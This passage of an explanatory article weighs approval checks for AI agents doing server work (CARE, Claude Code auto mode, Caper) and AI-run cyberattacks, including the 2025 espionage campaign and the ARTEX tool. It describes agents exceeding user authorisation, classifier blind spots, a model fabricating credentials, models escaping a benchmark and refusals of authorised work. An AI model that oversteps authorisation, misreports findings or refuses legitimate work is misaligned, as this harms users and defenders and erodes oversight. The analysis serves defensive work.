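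Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. It blocked 167 of the dangerous commands (75.9% recall) and 3 of the safe ones (a 0.91% false-alarm rate), so 98.2% of the commands it blocked were dangerous (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.64%. That high score obscures the 53 dangerous commands that CARE allowed, almost a quarter of the 220. The check took 2.32 milliseconds on average, and only 23 of the 549 commands went to the language model.

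The false-alarm rate would probably be higher on a server, because most of the safe commands in the test came from a general collection of shell commands, while administrators routinely run commands that look risky. CARE lists systemctl, the usual Linux program for restarting a service, among programs that can make lasting changes, and gives it a program score of 0.80. The total score is then at least 0.24, and under the published rules the program score is high enough for CARE to block the command without querying the model. An ordinary web server restart would apparently count as dangerous until somebody adjusted the rules.

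CARE also did worse on three collections of commands from other sources, with false-alarm rates between 8% and 13%. In another test, a language model wrote 600 attack commands, and 74.8% of them ran successfully in a sandbox with no check. With the full version of CARE, 52.5% ran successfully, compared with 37.3% when CARE used only its rules. The judge model had allowed commands that the rules had flagged, perhaps because it had also written them.

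CARE scores each command without considering the user's request or the earlier steps. It gives a command that deletes a test database the same score whether the user asked to delete the database or only asked how large it was. It also can't recognise harm caused by a series of commands that each look harmless.

CARE would also have allowed the web request that deleted PocketOS's database, unless something else in the command had raised the total score. It scores common programs for sending web requests at 0.40, which adds only 0.12 to the total.

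A shell also offers many ways to write the same command, and rule-based checks have failed for this reason, including one in an early version of Claude Code.

### What Claude Code's auto mode reviews

A language model that reviews commands can take the user's request into account. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to approve or block actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

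According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier skips actions that only read or search files. It also skips edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those with version control. It reviews shell commands, web requests and nearly everything else, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

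The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful, or the output of the commands, which might contain planted instructions. This protects the classifier from manipulation but also limits what it can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier can't check whose job that was.

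When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends.

One default rule targets something close to what PocketOS's agent did, by blocking searches for other credentials after a login fails.

### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

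When Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). Because this second sample is so small, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

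In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each permitted target had similar ones next to it that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

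| Test | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real sessions | 52 | About 9 | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| AmPermBench, file edits it never saw | 51 | 51 | 100% | None possible |

File edits explain part of the gap. When the agent couldn't find the usual program for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and the test counted this as deletion. These edits never reached the classifier because the file was in the project folder.

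Editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a cloud service, but many servers read their firewall rules and service settings from ordinary files, and an edit can take effect at the next restart. An administrator who starts Claude Code inside a folder of live configuration files may therefore exempt the most important changes from review. It's safer to let the agent edit a copy and have a person install the new version.

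Even if a perfect check had stopped all 51 file edits, auto mode would still have missed 64 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 45%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They don't consider the two results contradictory.

AmPermBench has weaknesses too. The storage task alone produced 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate falls to 64% (37 of 58). Another Claude model labelled which actions were unauthorised, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the agent, and it attempted each request once.

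An administrator's requests probably fall somewhere between the two tests. "Restart the web server on machine 12" leaves little to guess, but people also say "clear out the old backups". A follow-up, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of operations work, with confirmations turned off and instructions of varying clarity. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Wording that pointed to a shared or live system barely made them less willing to act. Vague targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing, which is another reason to name the exact target in the request.

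### Later tests

Anthropic's August article doesn't mention AmPermBench, but it describes improvements that address related problems. For example, the classifier now receives information about unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. After Anthropic made improvements in response to attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

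Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users choose their mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested CARE and auto mode on the same 682 tasks in *Shall We Approve?* Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step, 15.0% with CARE and 14.8% with auto mode. The share of tasks the agent finished safely also fell, from 57.4% with no approval step to 47.9% with CARE and 44.0% with auto mode. The researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use.

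The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard cleanup command that removes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines the command in its own file.

Caper first runs each command in a container with no network access. It lists the effects, such as changed files or attempts to read passwords, and a language model compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the container. With Caper, the share of the 682 tasks that resulted in harm fell to 6.7%.

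Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroyed a file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 69.6% of the dangerous tasks with CARE, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions and typically took about three seconds per decision.

Caper would suit a script that cleans up files. It can't rehearse a network scan, because the container has no network, and it can't undo an email or a request to a hosting company. The researchers also didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it, for example by writing a program that is harmless only during the rehearsal.

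### A thousand commands, five of them dangerous

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands during a week of server maintenance, and 5 of them are dangerous. CARE misses 24.09% of dangerous commands, so it would miss 5 × 0.2409 ≈ 1.2 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.91%, it would also raise 995 × 0.0091 ≈ 9 false alarms on the safe commands. The table gives the same estimates for the other judges. The last column assumes that a judge's misses are independent.

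| Judge | Expected misses out of 5 | Expected false alarms out of 995 | Chance that at least one dangerous command runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, as in Anthropic's experiment | 4.3 | At most about 30 | Over 99% |
| CARE | 1.2 | 9 | 75% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's first figures | 0.9 | 4 | 61% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's August experiment | 0.6 | Not reported | 44% |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench | 4.1 | 197 | Over 99% |

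These rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. CARE's dangerous commands included many known attack techniques, Anthropic's 52 actions came from real mistakes, and AmPermBench consisted only of ambiguous requests. The AmPermBench row would apply only if all 1,000 commands were as hard to judge as those requests. The figure of 30 false alarms for a person comes from the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject, and some of those rejections must be correct. The choice of five dangerous commands is arbitrary.

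The table's row for a person is probably too favourable. Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands after their first 50 prompts, and 950 of the 1,000 prompts here would come after that point. At that rate, a person would miss about 4.7 of the 5 dangerous commands. Reading every command properly, at ten seconds each, would take nearly three hours.

Even the judge that stopped 89% of dangerous commands has a 44% chance of letting through at least one of five dangerous commands. A single missed command could delete the only copy of a database, so approval checks work best for damage that an administrator can repair.

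### Commands that still need a person

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on. For server work, a person should approve any command that:

- deletes data, backups or encryption keys, unless somebody has tested restoring them;
- sends data or messages outside the organisation, or spends money beyond a set limit;
- could lock administrators out, such as a change to the firewall, the remote login service or the startup settings;
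- gives the agent more rights, or switches off logs or security checks;
- changes a live system when the request didn't name the exact target.

Most other commands don't need a person to approve them each time. An agent can read logs if they contain no secrets, scan the permitted range if a firewall enforces it, and make changes on a disposable copy. A classifier or a set of rules can still check these commands.

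In Claude Code, an administrator can enforce this list with permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that, in auto mode, "ask" rules take effect before the classifier reviews the command, so the user still gets a prompt. These rules can miss an action when a script performs it, so they don't replace a restricted account.

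Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking for approval less often isn't enough to make people careful. The approval prompt also needs to show more than the command. For a deletion, it could show the server's name, whether customers depend on that server, how much data will be lost and when somebody last restored the backup. Requiring the administrator to type the server's name would prevent approval by reflex.

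People may also review whole plans more carefully than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An administrator could approve a plan for a kernel upgrade, let the agent carry out the routine steps, and require a second approval just before the restart.

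## Use by attackers and the limits providers set

Approval checks protect users from an agent that misunderstands a request, but they don't stop an attacker, who will approve the scan and everything after it. Companies that provide language models therefore set their own limits on what customers may do. Network scans are among the hardest requests for them to judge, because a network's owner and an intruder can ask for the same thing.

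### The same scan for two purposes

An administrator who wants to switch off forgotten services on 203.0.113.0/24 and an attacker who wants to break in could both ask an agent which machines on that network accept remote logins. Their requests can match word for word, and the agent may write the same script and send the same 256 probes to port 22 for each of them.

The two scans differ in who owns the machines, whether the owner has agreed, and what happens afterwards. A model can verify very little of this:

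| Difference | The owner's scan | The intruder's scan | What the model can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company's own machines | Somebody else's machines | Public records show who holds a block of internet addresses, but not who is typing. Private ranges such as 10.1.1.0/24 have no public owner, because countless networks reuse them |
| Consent | Written permission | None | A statement or document in the conversation, which anyone could have written |
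| What follows | Closing services nobody needs | Trying to break in | Only what the user does next with the same agent |

In some cases, providers could ask users to prove that they control a system. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already require this of applicants, who can, for example, publish a code on the site. A similar test could work for a public web server, but not for office desktops on private addresses.

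The user's next action is often the best clue to a scan's purpose. Somebody who asks for a list of open ports and then tries stolen passwords has moved from taking an inventory to trying to gain access. But an authorised penetration tester may do that too, and a user can take the list and continue without the agent. The law on unauthorised access also depends on consent, and a probe doesn't show whether the system's owner gave it.

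### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

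The attackers connected Claude Code to mostly open-source security tools, including ordinary network scanners. The agents mapped several targets' networks at once, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. The attackers chose the targets themselves and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack and deciding which data to take. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, which it could not verify.

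Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests but doesn't show the calculation. In one of its examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed between about 1% and 14% of the combined time. That share understates their role, because choosing a government agency as the target takes seconds but matters more than any single scan.

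Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, as an administrator must. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about the details. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could check against their own records, so they can't use it to confirm the number of targets or the AI's share of the work. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, and its report ends by urging security teams to use AI. But the report is also embarrassing for Anthropic, since it shows that attackers used Claude for some time before anyone stopped them.

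### ARTEX, a testing tool that attackers adopted

ARTEX is the open-source framework that Roh and colleagues tested with fake secrets. Its developer published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). By August, attackers were using it against banks, governments, hospitals and many other kinds of organisation. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agents need little further help.

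The FBI reported in a 13 November alert that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The size of another case is unclear. According to the FBI's alert, an attack on users of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. But the text of the alert in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers only to "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the attackers may have entered far fewer systems.

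The European Commission confirmed in November that attackers had used a publicly available AI tool against it. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) states that the attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that it was ARTEX. The Commission had also taken several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption doesn't measure what the agents did. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

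Switzerland's cybersecurity agency reported five attacks with AI agents in the same month, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that two of the successful ones hit operators of critical infrastructure, without major disruption. Victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation whose firewall stopped an agent would have had little to report, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The agency gave ARTEX as an example of an AI agent tool but didn't say that the attackers had used it in these cases.

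### An attack with nobody in the loop

Google reported a more automated case on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found weaknesses in widely used software and attacked websites with no human involvement at any stage. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education sites.

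People still built the system and set it up. Its configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter the keys for AI services. Google inferred from Russian comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but this is weak evidence because anyone can write comments in Russian. Google didn't name a group or a state, and Otto's article doesn't give the number of victims.

Most attackers seem to remain more involved. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes a second FBI notice from December, reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

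The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often AI acts independently in attacks. By 17 November 2026, it had collected 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and assisted a person in 197. It did part of the attack work in 79 of 177 cases in 2026, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025.

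Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, so the public usually depends on one company or agency's account. The site counts only cases that people noticed and wrote up, so some of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject. But Google, the FBI and several European agencies all described attacks by agents in November 2026, so the trend is unlikely to be only one company's marketing.

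### How providers limit misuse

A usage policy is a set of rules that customers accept when they sign up. It can allow authorised security tests and forbid attacks. It can't stop anyone by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account and shows honest administrators what is allowed. Providers change these rules, so an administrator should read the current version before an agent scans anything. The administrator should also keep the system owner's written permission in case the provider asks about the scan.

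Developers also train models to refuse some requests. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable is more likely than its Claude Mythos to refuse to turn a known weakness into a working attack. Refusing these requests makes more sense than refusing scans, because defenders have to find a weakness before they can fix it, but fewer of them need a working attack.

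Refusals can still block legitimate work. Some agents in Lin and colleagues' study refused to take part in a test that the university had authorised. Fable refused to proofread Willison's article about the Hugging Face incident and passed the job to a less capable model.

Providers also use classifiers, like the one in auto mode, to look for misuse in requests or replies. OpenAI uses them in its public products to stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

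Even a good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million sessions are attacks, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are attacks. This is why a provider can't simply close every account that its classifier flags.

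Looking at an account's activity over time can help providers detect attacks. In the espionage campaign, each task seemed legitimate on its own, but Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. At its peak, the attackers' system made several requests a second. An administrator's agents can also work quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence of an attack, but a fast agent that moves across the networks of thirty unrelated organisations is much more suspicious.

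When providers identify an attacker, they can close the account. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign and banned accounts as it found them. SecurityBrief reports that Google also disabled accounts tied to misuse and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. A ban can't undo an intrusion, and the attacker may get access again through someone else's account.

Providers can also reserve their most capable cyber models for customers they have checked. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Virtual Uncle's blog post *Google Just Named OpenClaw in a Hacker Threat Report* reports that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model only to vetted users in May. This helps because a provider can verify that somebody works for a hospital's security team much more easily than it can verify the purpose of one scan. But a vetted employee could still scan somebody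 else's network, and a thief could use the employee's account. Small organisations with one part-time administrator may also find it hard to qualify.

### What the limits cost defenders

The clearest example of providers' limits harming defenders comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried using leading models, through commercial services, to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

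Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The staff used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The passwords and keys in the log also stayed inside the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that failed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune (2026) mentions only one model, without naming it.

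Willison argues that limits meant to make people safer may be making them less safe, because defenders face those limits while attackers can choose models without them. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, makes much the same complaint in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

The Hugging Face case supports this argument less than it first seemed to. When the company published its disclosure, it didn't know who was behind the attack, which turned out to come from OpenAI's own test with reduced safeguards. If anything, the attack shows what capable models may do without a provider's limits, not that criminals can easily get around them.

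Hugging Face still lost time at a critical point in its investigation, although it doesn't say how much, and a company without its expertise and hardware might have had no alternative. Hugging Face writes that the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that, before an incident, organisations choose and test a model they can run on their own computers. Providers could help by verifying security teams in advance, since a team already under attack can't wait days for approval.

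An administrator who only wants to scan an office network can get around a refusal by running Nmap without a model.

### Models and scanners outside the limits

A provider can't ban people from a model they run on their own computers, and anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. It attributed the popularity of one model family partly to its low price and lack of visible safeguards. ARTEX can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies' limits still affect some attackers.

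Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise blames "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the agents' tools give a typical attacker "no new capability". The agency also has not seen agents exploit any new weaknesses. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also found agents using standard tools.

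Attackers have had free port scanners for decades, so refusing ordinary port scans mostly inconveniences administrators who would use the results to close ports. This is a strong argument against such refusals, but a weaker one against limits on building new attacks, because models differ much more in their ability to do that.

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its models escaped, measures this. It contains 898 real software weaknesses, and an agent has to turn each one into a working attack in a test environment. Willison quotes these results from May 2026:

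| Model | Successes out of 898 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Each of the other combinations of model and agent | Fewer than 15 | Under 1.7% |

At the time, restricting the strongest models could have denied attackers an ability that most other models barely had. That benefit lasts only until unrestricted models catch up, and these results are already seven months old. Restrictions also do less to protect organisations with old, unpatched vulnerabilities, because attackers don't need the best model to exploit those.

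### What speed and delay are worth

Even if an agent uses no new tools, it can save an attacker a lot of time and may let someone with little skill attempt a complicated attack. The evidence for the time saved is better than the evidence about skill. In Anthropic's examples, a person spent minutes supervising work that took the agent hours, and the FBI reports intrusions that took less than three hours. ITPro quotes John Hultquist of Google on criminals who carried out a mass attack in six hours.

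Those are only examples of fast attacks, and nobody has published a fair comparison with similar attacks by people. The FBI states that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks, but its alert doesn't measure the attackers' skill. An experienced team using a new tool could produce the same results.

Agents also produce many failed attempts. Otto reports that after PHP, a programming language used by many websites, received fixes for two weaknesses on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. Google counted 22 previously unknown weaknesses under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, but one unusual month isn't enough evidence that AI caused the increase.

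Slowing attackers down helps because defenders need time to install fixes. If an administrator installs a fix ten days after its release, the server is exposed for two days when attackers need eight days to build a working attack, and for nine days when they need one. The NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses in systems without the latest fixes. According to The Record, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, has urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws.

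No public study measures how much delay the providers' limits cause. The withdrawal of ARTEX is a discouraging example of acting late. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and eventually removed it from GitHub. Copies remained available. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and authorised testers rather than attackers, but the removal didn't stop the tool from spreading.

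A limit that a provider sets before releasing a model is more likely to delay attackers, because the provider keeps the model on its own computers and nobody can copy it from a public page. The delay helps only if defenders use the time to improve their security. The NCSC believes that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen agents do. It also finds that current attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. An administrator who scans the office network now can close a forgotten login service before an attacker's agent finds it.
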